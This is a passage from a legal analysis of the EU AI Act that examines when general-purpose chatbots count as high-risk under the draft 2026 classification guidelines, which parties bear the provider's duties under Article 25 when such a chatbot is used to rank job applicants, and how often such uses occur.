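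*Brain Products* and recital 19 of the 2017 regulation on medical devices support the opposite view. The recital excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in healthcare, and a general chatbot fits that description well. Under *Brain Products*, the chatbot's ability to suggest a diagnosis would be no more decisive than ActiveTwo's ability to record a patient's heartbeat. A provider could also cite the wristbands, though that comparison is weak. As Sidley observes, the possibility that hospitals could later print patient data on the wristbands did not affect their classification at the point of supply. But a printed wristband still only identifies the patient, while a chatbot can suggest a diagnosis as soon as it is on the market.

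The outcome probably depends on how the provider presents the product. A general assistant is likely to fall outside the device rules if its provider promotes no medical use and tells users to see a doctor. A separate health mode that interprets test results and recommends treatment is likely to be covered, though under *Snitem* the rest of the product could stay outside the rules. A provider that has no health mode but runs an advertisement in which a father asks the chatbot about his child's rash is a harder case. Under *Diagramm Halbach* the advertisement looks like a statement about use, and the chatbot also has the advertised function, so the provider may have made a medical device without meaning to.

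### What the concept assumes

The case law works best for a product with clearly separate parts. In *Snitem*, Philips could identify which part of its software checked doses and which part stored records. A chatbot user might ask what a drug's leaflet says about alcohol, and then whether the drug is safe with her other medicines. The first answer is the kind of information the Court considered non-medical, and the second is the kind it considered medical. But the same model gives both answers through the same text box, so the provider has no module that it could certify separately.

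Contracts can blur the boundaries further. *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article in CEE Legal Matters, describes a hypothetical in which OpenAI forbids the use of ChatGPT for screening CVs but makes an exception for a few valuable clients. It is unclear whether all of ChatGPT would then be high-risk. One could argue that the clients have a separate system because theirs has a different purpose. But *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) finds no criterion in the Act for deciding whether two systems on the market at the same time are the same system.

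Under product law, a manufacturer is also expected to know what its product is for. In its 2026 draft guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to describe a system's intended use and functions unambiguously. No description could list every use of a general chatbot, and a short one such as "helps with any task" is useless to anyone who has to test the system.

A chatbot's provider may know far more about how its product is used than BioSemi did. BioSemi could not see inside its customers' laboratories, but a provider that hosts its own chatbot may learn from its records that employers use it to rank applicants every day. This knowledge does not by itself change the intended purpose, which depends on what the provider specifies. So a provider can know about a use without legally intending it, and it saves money if the use stays unintended. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying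 and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that assess their own systems find ways to land in a lower risk class. They focus mainly on how companies measure risk, but a company can adjust a statement of purpose even more easily than a measurement.

The rules also rely on the product's function staying the same. Under Article 9, providers test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance to suit the intended purpose. The conformity assessment then holds until someone makes a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. Similar rules apply to other products. White & Case's *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce* describes a three-condition test for when a modified product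 counts as new and needs a new declaration of conformity.

Ferrario shows that this procedure in effect identifies a system by its function. He considers it reasonable to equate function with intended purpose for most high-risk systems, but thinks large language models need more care. Suppose an update enables a general assistant to read X-rays. This is quite a different function, but the assistant's stated purpose is still to help with any task. The change could still be substantial if it affected compliance with a requirement such as accuracy, but the appropriate level of accuracy also depends on the purpose. Users can also change what the assistant does with a single sentence, and an agent may take on a new task without being asked.

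Ferrario recommends that providers state intended purposes more precisely and in a form that others can test. This would help with specialised tools. The provider of a general-purpose system, however, would have to either list an enormous number of purposes or actually restrict what the system does.

### Why the concept may still work

Courts have already dealt with multi-purpose products. ActiveTwo could have been used in a laboratory or a clinic. The Philips software mixed administrative and medical functions, and the Court classified it function by function. Under the same approach to the AI Act, courts could treat a chatbot's recruitment feature as high-risk without treating the whole chatbot that way, at least where the provider offers recruitment as a distinct feature. Courts also treat a manufacturer's advertising as evidence, so they don't simply accept the label it chooses.

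Lawmakers also have good reasons to consider purpose. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act weighs a system's potential harm against the legitimate purposes it serves. Their example is the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has an exception for medical and safety uses even though those systems intrude on employees just as much as the banned ones. Under a test of capability alone, this exception would be impossible, and BioSemi would have had to certify a research instrument as a medical device.

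The weak point is enforcement. Mengozzi thought courts would rarely need his exception for disguised medical devices, because hospitals buy only certified ones. He added that other safety rules, such as those for electrical equipment, would still apply to products without medical certification. Employers do not buy chatbots the way hospitals buy medical devices. A manager who wants forty CVs ranked will probably open whatever chatbot the firm already pays for, without looking for a CE marking. Mengozzi's exception would not apply to the chatbot either, because it covers only products with a solely medical purpose, and a general-purpose system has no sole purpose.

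It is also uncertain how much of the device case law would apply to the AI Act. The two definitions are so similar that the Court has reason to read them alike. But in *Brain Products* and *Snitem* it relied partly on a recital that expressly excludes general-purpose software, and the AI Act has no such recital. A provider that cites those rulings to keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class would therefore have a weaker case than BioSemi had. A regulator that cites *Diagramm Halbach* would have a different problem, because the Court there treated objective function as a requirement in addition to the manufacturer's intention, not as a substitute for it.

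## When does a general-purpose system count as high-risk?

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a chatbot offered for all purposes as high-risk unless its provider rules out the uses in Annex III. This is stricter than the Court of Justice has been with medical devices. The test for general-purpose systems takes up one paragraph of the draft, which has more than 130 pages of examples according to a law firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

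### The test in paragraph 12

The test consists of four questions, most of them about the provider's materials. The European Commission uses that term to mean instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documentation.

1. Do the materials present the system as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions?
2. Do they consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses?
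3. Are high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do?
4. Do the product's advertising, examples or positioning promote the uses that the provider claims to exclude?

A general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider markets it broadly without consistently excluding high-risk uses. The Commission writes that this rule applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and foreseeable, but does not limit it to those cases. Feasibility still helps establish what a broad claim covers. Nobody would take a text-only chatbot's "helps with any task" to include remote biometric identification, because the chatbot cannot search CCTV footage for a face. The claim does cover ranking job applicants, which the chatbot can do and any provider can expect employers to ask for. An exclusion in the terms of service does not count if the marketing promotes the excluded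 use.

Suppose five providers sell the same chatbot with different materials. The draft would probably lead to these results:

| The provider's materials | Result |
| --- | --- |
| "Helps with any task", with no exclusions | High-risk |
| The terms of service exclude all Annex III uses, but an advertisement shows a manager shortlisting applicants | High-risk |
| The terms, usage policy, help pages and advertising all exclude Annex III uses | Not high-risk |
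| All materials exclude every Annex III use except the grading of exams, which they do not mention | High-risk |
| The usage policy allows employers to rank applicants if a person reviews the results | High-risk |

The provider that forgot to exclude exam grading would have a high-risk chatbot, even though grading is only one of the chatbot's thousands of uses. This is stricter than *Snitem*, where only the software's medical modules needed the CE marking. A provider that wants to serve recruiters therefore has a reason to sell them a separate product and exclude recruitment from its general one.

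The European Commission explains in paragraph 70 that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III. Human involvement can matter for the Article 6(3) exemption, but a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a person to check the results.

The test also does not depend on how customers actually use the system. Providers must classify a system before they put it on the market, and under paragraph 78 it can be high-risk before anyone has used it. A provider could not avoid the classification by showing that no employer had ever used the system to rank applicants. If the provider had consistently excluded recruitment, even a large number of requests to rank applicants would not by themselves make a chatbot high-risk.

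DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. A provider can rebut it only through its own materials. The provider assesses its system first, but authorities can check that assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

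### The same task for different users

The European Commission's examples of systems that are not high-risk include a university chatbot that answers questions about admission requirements and a court chatbot that tells website visitors about deadlines and documents. Either could run on the same model as ChatGPT. They are not high-risk because they only give general information. If the university's chatbot also assessed applicants for the admissions office, it would be high-risk.

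The draft's employment examples show how much a system's classification depends on who uses it, although none of them is a general assistant. A tool that ranks CVs for a recruiter is high-risk, but one that helps a candidate adapt her CV to a vacancy is not. The same is true in education and law. Language software is not high-risk if students use it by choice and it leads to no recognised certificate, whereas a system that grades coursework towards a final mark is high-risk. Lawyers can prepare court documents with an AI system that is not high-risk, but a system meant to help a judge apply the law to the facts of a case is high-risk.

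A general chatbot can do all of these things, for anyone. Its provider can still write rules that distinguish between them, for instance by forbidding employers from using it to assess applicants while allowing applicants to use it to work on their own CVs. Writing such a rule is much easier than building the filters that the rejected Article Z would have required.

Some of the draft's distinctions are finer than users would expect. It exempts a system that writes job descriptions if a recruiter has already set the tasks and qualifications, but treats the system as high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the post. A manager who asks a chatbot for an advertisement for a night nurse will probably get a list of qualifications with it. Few managers would think of that request as regulated, but a provider's exclusion for recruitment would need to cover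 it, and an exclusion that mentioned only "screening applicants" might not.

In another example, a writing assistant that improves the language of promotion reports is exempt under Article 6(3) if managers have already completed their evaluations and the assistant does not alter the outcome. A provider might therefore be safe in letting employers use its chatbot to polish their evaluations, but not to produce them.

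The exemption in Article 6(3) is unlikely to help a provider that excludes no uses from its system's intended purpose. The Commission reads the exemption's four conditions narrowly, and the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. If a chatbot's purpose includes recruitment in general, it includes scoring and ranking applicants, which is profiling.

### What counts as an exclusion

Under paragraph 12, providers should describe limits on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. The European Commission gives no sample wording. In its response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the software industry association BSA asks the Commission for examples of contracts and documentation that would be enough. The request is reasonable because several common-sense solutions may fail.

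A provider could list the high-risk uses it forbids, which would be clearer than forbidding "all uses that are high-risk under the AI Act". A manager would need to know Annex III to understand the general wording. However, that wording covers every high-risk use and would stay up to date when the Commission adds uses to the annex, whereas the provider would have to update a list.

A provider that allows a use on certain conditions has accepted that use, not excluded it. Conditions on credit scoring, for example, are better evidence for a high-risk purpose than against it. A clause that makes customers responsible for obeying the law does not exclude any use either.

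Marketing may be the bigger obstacle. DLA Piper notes that many providers of general-purpose systems explicitly promote them for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Those providers would have to change their sales materials as well as their terms. For example, a provider that excludes recruitment everywhere can no longer advertise its general assistant to recruiters.

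It is less clear whether a provider must also change the product. The draft guidelines call for a coherent description and do not mention technical barriers. On that wording, a provider with consistent paperwork can keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class even if the chatbot still ranks CVs for anyone who asks. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns that contractual exclusions without "coherent operational substance" will not protect providers, which may be wise advice but goes further than the draft.

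The test's main weakness as protection for job applicants is that a provider's exclusion of recruitment changes neither the quality of the ranking nor any bias in it. An exclusion may still do some good. A large employer's legal department will probably notice it and look for a certified tool instead, and an employer that ignores it may have to take on the provider's duties. But a small firm's manager who never reads the terms will neither look for a certified tool nor take on those duties.

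A chatbot's own replies might also affect whether it counts as high-risk. Suppose the provider's materials exclude recruitment, but when a manager asks the chatbot whether it can screen applicants, it says yes and invites her to upload their CVs. Article 3(12) lists the provider's "statements" as evidence of intended purpose. A regulator could argue that the reply is such a statement, because the provider built the chatbot and controls its instructions. The provider could answer that it never approved the reply and that a model's output is not information the provider has supplied about the product. The draft does not settle this. A careful provider would train or instruct its chatbot to describe its limits correctly, even if the provider does not block the excluded uses.

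### Does the Act support the test?

The best argument for paragraph 12 is that general words cover particular cases. A provider that advertises help with "any task at work" has offered to rank job applicants as much as to draft emails. Courts read a manufacturer's materials from the recipient's perspective, and an office manager who reads "any task" has no reason to think recruitment is excluded. Without such a rule, companies would also have a reason to be vague, because they could escape the duties for a CV-ranking tool by selling the same function under a broader description.

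However, Article 3(12) refers to a "specific" context of use, and "any task" specifies no context. If the Court of Justice adapted its "specifically medical" test from *Snitem*, it might ask whether a system is specifically intended for recruitment, which a general assistant is not.

The Commission's wording adds to the doubt, because it says a system's intended purpose "will be deemed" to include high-risk uses. Lawyers use "deemed" when the law treats something as true whether or not it is. Legislators can create legal fictions like this, but the Commission is only interpreting the Act here.

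Foreseeability causes a separate problem. In paragraph 10, the European Commission defines intended purpose to exclude reasonably foreseeable misuse. Two paragraphs later, it treats the foreseeability of a use as a reason to include that use in the intended purpose. These positions are compatible if foreseeability only helps to interpret a provider's broad claims. For example, a claim that a system can do "any task" plausibly covers what customers will predictably do with it, so those uses are not misuse. But if a use counted as intended merely because it was foreseeable and the provider had not mentioned it, foreseeable misuse of general-purpose systems would include little beyond the uses that providers had expressly forbidden.

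Paragraph 77 points towards the narrower interpretation. In it, the European Commission equates "intended to be used" with the purpose "as defined by the provider", and concludes that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if this purpose includes none of the listed uses. The paragraph is consistent with the test only if a provider's promise to help with everything counts as defining a purpose that includes those uses.

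A footnote on public tenders supports the same interpretation. The Commission says there that a system for choosing between tender offers does not become high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating a self-employed person's offer, as long as it does not in practice select or evaluate the person instead of the offer. But a tender tool has a definite purpose, whereas a general chatbot's purpose is vague and has to be inferred largely from its capabilities.

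Another view, taken by DLA Piper, is that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose by choosing its specific use. No general assistant would then be high-risk until someone put it to a listed use. The view is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use that the provider intends.

The Act's text probably supports a somewhat narrower test than the one in the draft. A provider that offers its assistant "for any task at work, including HR" has a weak case for staying outside the high-risk class. If it writes only "any task", the provider and the regulator both have a serious argument. If it sells a writing assistant and never mentions employment, a regulator would have to argue mostly that managers will predictably use it on job applications, and Article 3(12) gives little support for that argument.

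### The consultation

The Commission consulted on high-risk classification in mid-2025, held workshops that December, and published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. It asked for comments by 23 June and later extended the deadline to 23 July, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* by the compliance company Secure Privacy.

Business groups complained that the draft guidelines could make too many systems high-risk, including general-purpose AI. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported this as the consultation closed. In its response, BSA argued that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. The Act does assume that some of these systems are not high-risk, since Article 25 covers people who change such a system's purpose in a way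 that makes it high-risk. But the category survives under the draft because a provider can keep its system from being high-risk by consistently excluding the listed uses. Article 25 would then apply to customers who ignore the exclusion.

BSA repeated its criticism in September. *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that the draft turns the intended-purpose test into a "capability test", because no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. BSA is right that providers cannot prevent every such use, but the draft requires them only to exclude those uses clearly and avoid promoting them.

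BSA's proposal that the Commission delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses might backfire. The sentence before it already makes a broadly marketed system without consistent exclusions high-risk, without mentioning feasibility. If the Commission deleted only the later sentence, providers would lose their best textual argument that a broad claim does not cover uses their system is incapable of. To get the result it wants, BSA would need the Commission to rewrite the earlier sentence too.

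Under the alternative in BSA's July response, a system would not be high-risk if the provider presented it as general-purpose and made clear that it was not designed specifically for high-risk uses. Almost any chatbot provider could truthfully say this while welcoming recruiters as customers. BSA also objects that providers may be unable to see or control what customers do with their systems. This is a stronger argument about who should carry the duties than about classification, because a provider can always control its own marketing.

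Criticism from civil society went partly in the opposite direction. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* summarises the response of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation. CDT Europe warned the Commission against reading Annex III too broadly or too narrowly, and said several of the draft's exclusions were based on too narrow a reading. It also noted that general-purpose models may become high-risk in use even if the original provider didn't intend it, and asked the Commission to specify when a deployer takes over the provider's duties.

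The organisation also objected that some examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class. The complaint fits one example in the draft well, in which an exam supervisor suspects a student of cheating and has an AI system analyse the student's typing and mouse movements to confirm or reject the suspicion. The European Commission exempts this system as one that improves the result of a completed human activity, but the system evaluates one student's behaviour, which looks very much like profiling. If such examples stay in the final version, providers that allow high-risk uses only with human review will be able to cite them, despite the general rule in paragraph 70.

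The guidelines were still a draft in September 2026. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that departs from it should keep a justification on file. A court could still agree with the provider, but the Court of Justice is unlikely to rule on paragraph 12 before the Annex III duties begin to apply in December 2027.

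## Who bears the duties when a general-purpose system is put to a high-risk use?

A company with sixty employees advertises for a warehouse manager and gets 200 applications. Its HR manager uploads them to the general assistant the company already pays for, asks for a ranking, and invites the top ten to interviews. Suppose this happens in 2028, when the Annex III duties apply, and the vendor built the assistant on its own model. Annex III covers ranking applicants, so somebody should have carried out a conformity assessment first. Whether the vendor or the company had to do so depends mostly on what the vendor has published about the product.

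### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) transfers the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Article 25(1)(c), which matters most for general assistants, does the same for any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party who modifies the intended purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk" so that it becomes high-risk. The clause expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

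If this clause applies to the company, it must write the technical file, run a quality management system, sign the declaration of conformity and affix a CE marking to an assistant it rents by the month. The company also remains the deployer.

If the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, the company is only a deployer, and its duties are much lighter and manageable for a firm of sixty people. It has to follow the instructions for use, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them.

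A provider must finish the conformity assessment before putting the system into service, which the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. If typing a request can make the company a provider, the company is in breach as soon as the HR manager submits it. The clause would therefore effectively ban most small employers from using such an assistant to rank applicants.

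### What the original provider owes

Under Article 25(2), once the company has become the provider, the vendor stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". This presumably means the assistant as this company uses it, since the vendor remains the provider for all its other customers. The vendor must still cooperate closely with the company and supply the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply.

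The Act already contained that general duty in 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, made it more specific. Where relevant, the vendor must now:

- supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance
- tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes
- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

These could help the company a great deal. If the vendor knew that its assistant tends to favour the applications at the top of a long upload, it would have to tell the company. Technical access might mean a test account that stays on one version of the assistant, so the company can rerun the 200 applications in a different order. The company would probably not get the model itself or the full training data, because Article 25(5) protects trade secrets.

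None of these duties apply if the vendor has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 version of this exception mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation, which left some room to argue that the vendor still owed other help. The Omnibus spelled out the vendor's duties, but it also added cooperation to the exception, which removed that argument and made it easier for the vendor to avoid all its duties.

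The exception is loosely drafted. It begins "This paragraph shall not apply", and that paragraph includes the sentence that ends the vendor's role as provider. On a literal reading, a vendor that excludes high-risk uses would remain a provider alongside the company. A court would probably reject that reading, because the rest of the exception concerns only cooperation and documentation.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool or component used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplied items covered. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

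This provision suits a software firm that builds a recruitment product on another developer's model, because the firm can negotiate with its suppliers while it is planning the product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the provider of an agent and the provider of its model may well be different companies with different duties. The provision suits the warehouse company badly, because if the vendor had used someone else's model, the company might need an agreement with a developer it has never dealt with.

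Article 25(4) has no exception for vendors that exclude high-risk uses, so the company might try to use it to get the help that Article 25(2) denies, arguing that the vendor has supplied an AI system "used" in a high-risk system. This argument is weak because the assistant is the whole high-risk system here, not a part of one. The exception in Article 25(2) would also be almost pointless if customers were still entitled to an agreement under Article 25(4) whenever they put a system to an excluded use.

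### The same ranking with four vendors

The table is based on the European Commission's draft test for when a general-purpose system is high-risk. It is also based on the disputed assumption that the company's use of the assistant can modify the assistant's purpose.

| What the vendor does | Provider | What the company can obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertises the assistant for recruitment | Vendor | Instructions for use and a CE-marked system |
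| Offers help with "any task at work" and does not mention recruitment | Vendor | The same |
| Excludes recruitment and all other high-risk uses in all its materials | Company | No help under Article 25(2) |
| Excludes them in its terms but shows a ranking of applicants in an advertisement | Vendor | Instructions for use and a CE-marked system |

The case is easy when the vendor advertises the assistant for recruitment. The vendor's instructions for use must then state how accurate the assistant is, which circumstances may create risks and how people should oversee it. The company using the assistant has no right to the technical file, which the vendor keeps for the authorities, but doesn't need it. If the vendor has ignored its duties, the company can't make up for that with extra paperwork and should stop using the assistant for recruitment.

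The silent vendor would have duties whether or not the draft test survives, but the test affects which ones. A court might reject it and hold that an offer to help with "any task" is too vague to include recruitment. The company would then have added that purpose itself and become the provider. The vendor would still owe the company documentation, warnings about failure modes and technical access, because it never mentioned high-risk uses and so has not "clearly specified" anything about them.

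The vendor with the contradictory materials is in a similar position. Under the draft guidelines, its advertisement defeats the exclusion in its terms. If a court nevertheless decided that the company was the provider, the company could argue that the vendor had not clearly ruled out a use it promoted. The vendor would reply that Article 25(2) requires only a clear statement, whereas the draft guidelines require consistency across all materials. The wording gives that reply some support, but few readers would call a prohibition clear when the advertising invites the prohibited use.

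### Two readings of who is responsible

DLA Piper argues in a June 2026 article that companies that use a multi-purpose system define its purpose, and so may take on provider obligations under Article 25. It says the draft guidelines "largely confirm" that whoever determines and directs a high-risk use bears the regulatory burden, and it treats the draft's presumption against broadly marketed systems as an important nuance.

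The presumption weakens this view more than the word "nuance" suggests. If broad marketing makes recruitment part of the vendor's intended purpose, a company that uses the assistant to rank applicants is using it as intended. The company has modified nothing, so it remains a deployer. DLA Piper's account therefore applies when the vendor has properly excluded recruitment, but not when the vendor has promised help with everything.

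Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Boiling the Frog*. The paper is mainly a benchmark of whether office agents can be led step by step into unsafe actions, but its legal section discusses an employee who has a general-purpose agent prioritise or filter job applications. They reason that someone must be the provider, and that the purpose of a product marketed as a general assistant seems to include every listed use its vendor has not consistently forbidden. They accept that the employee starts the high-risk use. But they argue, citing the draft guidelines, that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and conclude that the assistant's provider bears the duties in Articles 9 to 17.

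The part about marketing follows the draft closely. The part about human involvement relies on a passage about a different subject, people checking a system's results. If that passage meant that no user could change a system's purpose, Article 25(1)(c) could never apply to a deployer. Bisconti and colleagues do not address that clause in their example. They don't need the passage for a vendor that markets its assistant broadly and excludes nothing, because the marketing alone makes that vendor the provider. For a vendor that excludes recruitment everywhere, their conclusion would contradict their own account of how a purpose is defined.

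So the two readings conflict over vendors whose materials cover recruitment, either expressly or through a broad promise. DLA Piper's premise fails for a vendor that advertises recruitment, because the vendor intends that use. If the vendor doesn't mention recruitment, the draft guidelines support Bisconti and colleagues, and the company would become the provider only if a court rejected the draft's presumption.

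### Does using an assistant modify its purpose?

If the vendor excludes recruitment in all its materials, it is not obvious that the company "modifies" anything when it uploads some files and types a request, without retraining or reprogramming the assistant.

The company has a reasonable argument that it does not. The provider specifies the intended purpose in its own materials, which a customer cannot rewrite. The HR manager's request also fits the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse well. Medical device law offers some support. Under the 2017 regulation, a person who changes a device's intended purpose takes on the manufacturer's obligations, but a doctor who uses a device outside its instructions does not normally become its manufacturer.

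But unlike the device rule, Article 25(1)(c) names deployers, and the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system. If use alone could never modify a system's purpose, many deployers of general-purpose systems would seem to have no way to fall under the clause. The clause also refers to modifying the purpose, whereas the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to the system itself. And Recital 85 states that general-purpose systems may be used as high-risk systems without being built into another product.

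The consequences also count against the company's argument. If the company's use modified nothing, the ranking would have no high-risk provider. The company would not be the deployer of a high-risk system either, so it would not have to assign oversight under Article 26 or tell the 200 applicants about the ranking. Employers would then have a reason to prefer assistants whose vendors forbid the use the employers intend.

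A possible compromise is to ask whether the company has given the assistant a settled new purpose, for example by saving a "rank applicants" template, writing the assistant into its hiring procedure or telling managers to use it for every vacancy. A manager who tries the assistant once has arguably only misused it. This test gives "modify" a distinct meaning, and a settled purpose would leave evidence that an inspector could look for. However, the Act does not draw this line, and an applicant whom the assistant ranked 150th is affected in the same way whether or not the company uses it again.

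It would also leave open what happens when a manager breaks the company's own rules. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", and it is debatable whether a use the company has forbidden counts. The amended Article 4 requires the company to support its staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any particular employee understands the rules. A company that had trained its managers and blocked the use where it could would have a much better case than one that had only bought sixty licences.

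The broader reading of Article 25(1)(c) seems better for organised, repeated use, because it gives the reference to deployers some effect, but the answer for a single request is quite uncertain.

### The small employer and the vendor that owes no help

If the company's use does make it the provider, the company must describe in its technical file how the assistant works and what data it was trained on, and must show that the data was suitable for the task. Only the vendor has that information, and the vendor has no duty to share it because it excluded high-risk uses.

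The company can test the assistant from outside, for example by swapping men's and women's names on otherwise identical applications or comparing its ranking with an experienced recruiter's. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they apply a list of safeguards. The company might well find a serious problem through such tests, but it cannot learn from them what the training data contained, and the vendor may replace the underlying model a week later.

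The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies set up a quality management system in a simpler way that was previously open only to microenterprises. A company with sixty employees would normally qualify. These companies may also use a simplified form for the technical documentation, but the form does not help a company that lacks the information to complete it.

There are still good reasons for the exception. Without it, any customer could acquire a right to a vendor's documentation by ignoring the vendor's terms, and a vendor with a hundred thousand business customers might face many requests for documentation to support a use it never wanted. Employers who read a clear exclusion also know to buy a tool made for recruitment instead, and those who go ahead anyway have little cause for complaint when the vendor refuses to help.

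The exception causes a problem when combined with the draft guidelines. Under the guidelines, a vendor that markets its assistant broadly without mentioning high-risk uses is the provider of a high-risk system. If the vendor instead excludes those uses throughout its materials, it avoids both the provider's duties and the duty to help whoever takes them over. The law firm Slaughter and May already suggests that vendors of broadly applicable systems may want to revisit their sales materials and terms of use.

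As a result, the new list of duties in Article 25(2) would seldom bind the vendor of a general assistant. When a customer becomes the provider, the usual reason will be that the vendor has excluded the use, which also ends the vendor's duty to help. The list would still matter for a vendor that limits its product without forbidding any use, for example by selling an assistant only for drafting replies to customers. The draft accepts consistent limits as an alternative to an exclusion. But because that vendor has not specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, an employer that used it to rank applicants could demand help.

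Defenders of the rule can reply that whoever controls the context in which a system is used should be responsible for that use. The company wrote the job description, chose the criteria and decided that nobody would read the other 190 applications. The vendor cannot tell from a request whether the customer will rely on the ranking or just glance at it. Employers are also liable for discriminatory hiring under other laws, whatever tools they use.

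This argument is convincing for a deployer's duties, which largely concern such choices, but less so for a provider's duties, many of which concern training data, accuracy and robustness. The company can decide to read all 200 applications, but it cannot control what the assistant learned about warehouse managers. The Act normally divides the duties roughly this way, much as the Mozilla Foundation had recommended. But Article 25(1)(c) gives both sets to the company, which is workable only if the vendor has to share what it knows.

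### Supervision and the missing guidelines

Two authorities may have to deal with the same ranking. The AI Office supervises the vendor, because the assistant runs on the vendor's own model, while a national market surveillance authority supervises the company. To decide whether the company is a provider or a deployer, the national authority must assess the vendor's intended purpose, which is also a matter for the AI Office. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act against the vendor, and under the recitals of the Omnibus the AI Office should say within four months whether it intends to do so. The two authorities may interpret the vendor's advertising differently.

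Guidelines could prevent some of these conflicts. *Article 96* (European Commission, online edition of the Act) requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying Article 25 and, since the Omnibus, on the deployer's duties in Article 26. In December 2025 the Commission announced that the AI Office would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). A Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists the value-chain guidelines separately from those planned on substantial modification.

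The Commission does not appear to have published either set as of early December 2026. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's May draft covers only classification, with guidance on compliance to follow.

The Commission has made more progress on a narrower duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain deployers must carry out. On 16 November 2026 it published a draft template for the assessment, described in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with a consultation open until 15 January 2027. An accompanying draft notice explains how the assessment relates to the provider's obligations. A town council that used a high-risk system to rank applicants would need to carry out the assessment. The warehouse company would not, because for recruitment the duty covers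 only public bodies and private companies that provide public services.

The guidelines on Article 25 would be far more useful to the warehouse company, especially if they covered when using a system counts as modifying its intended purpose and how clearly a vendor must exclude high-risk uses. Until the Commission publishes them, an employer that wants software to rank applicants is safest with a vendor that openly sells its product for recruitment, because that vendor cannot plausibly deny being the provider.

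## How often are general-purpose systems put to high-risk uses, and how do they perform?

Employers use AI to review job applications, and judges in at least two EU countries have used ChatGPT while writing judgments. The frequency of such uses is harder to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic have analysed huge numbers of chatbot conversations, but they sort the conversations by topic or task, and neither gives a figure for Annex III uses as a whole. Whether a conversation falls under Annex III usually depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

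### What people ask chatbots to do

A 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists covers personal ChatGPT accounts. About 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, 24% for information and 24% for help with writing, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Aaron Chatterji, a co-author of the study, says in Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* that 27% of the use was for work.

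OpenAI's categories mix uses that the AI Act treats very differently, as these invented examples show.

| Category | Share of messages | Outside Annex III | Probably within Annex III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutoring and teaching | About 10% | A pupil asks for help with fractions | A school asks which level of maths class a pupil should join |
| Editing or critiquing the user's text | 10.6% | An applicant asks how to improve her CV | A manager asks which of two applications is stronger |
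| Seeking information | 24% | A tenant asks how housing benefit works | A benefits officer asks whether a particular tenant qualifies |

The study also leaves out accounts that employers pay for, where high-risk use is perhaps most likely. The warehouse company from the previous section pays for an assistant for its staff, so a study of personal accounts would not include its ranking of 200 applicants.

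A share of high-risk use small enough to round to zero in a table of percentages could still mean a lot of decisions. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages served an Annex III use, that would be 250,000 messages a day worldwide.

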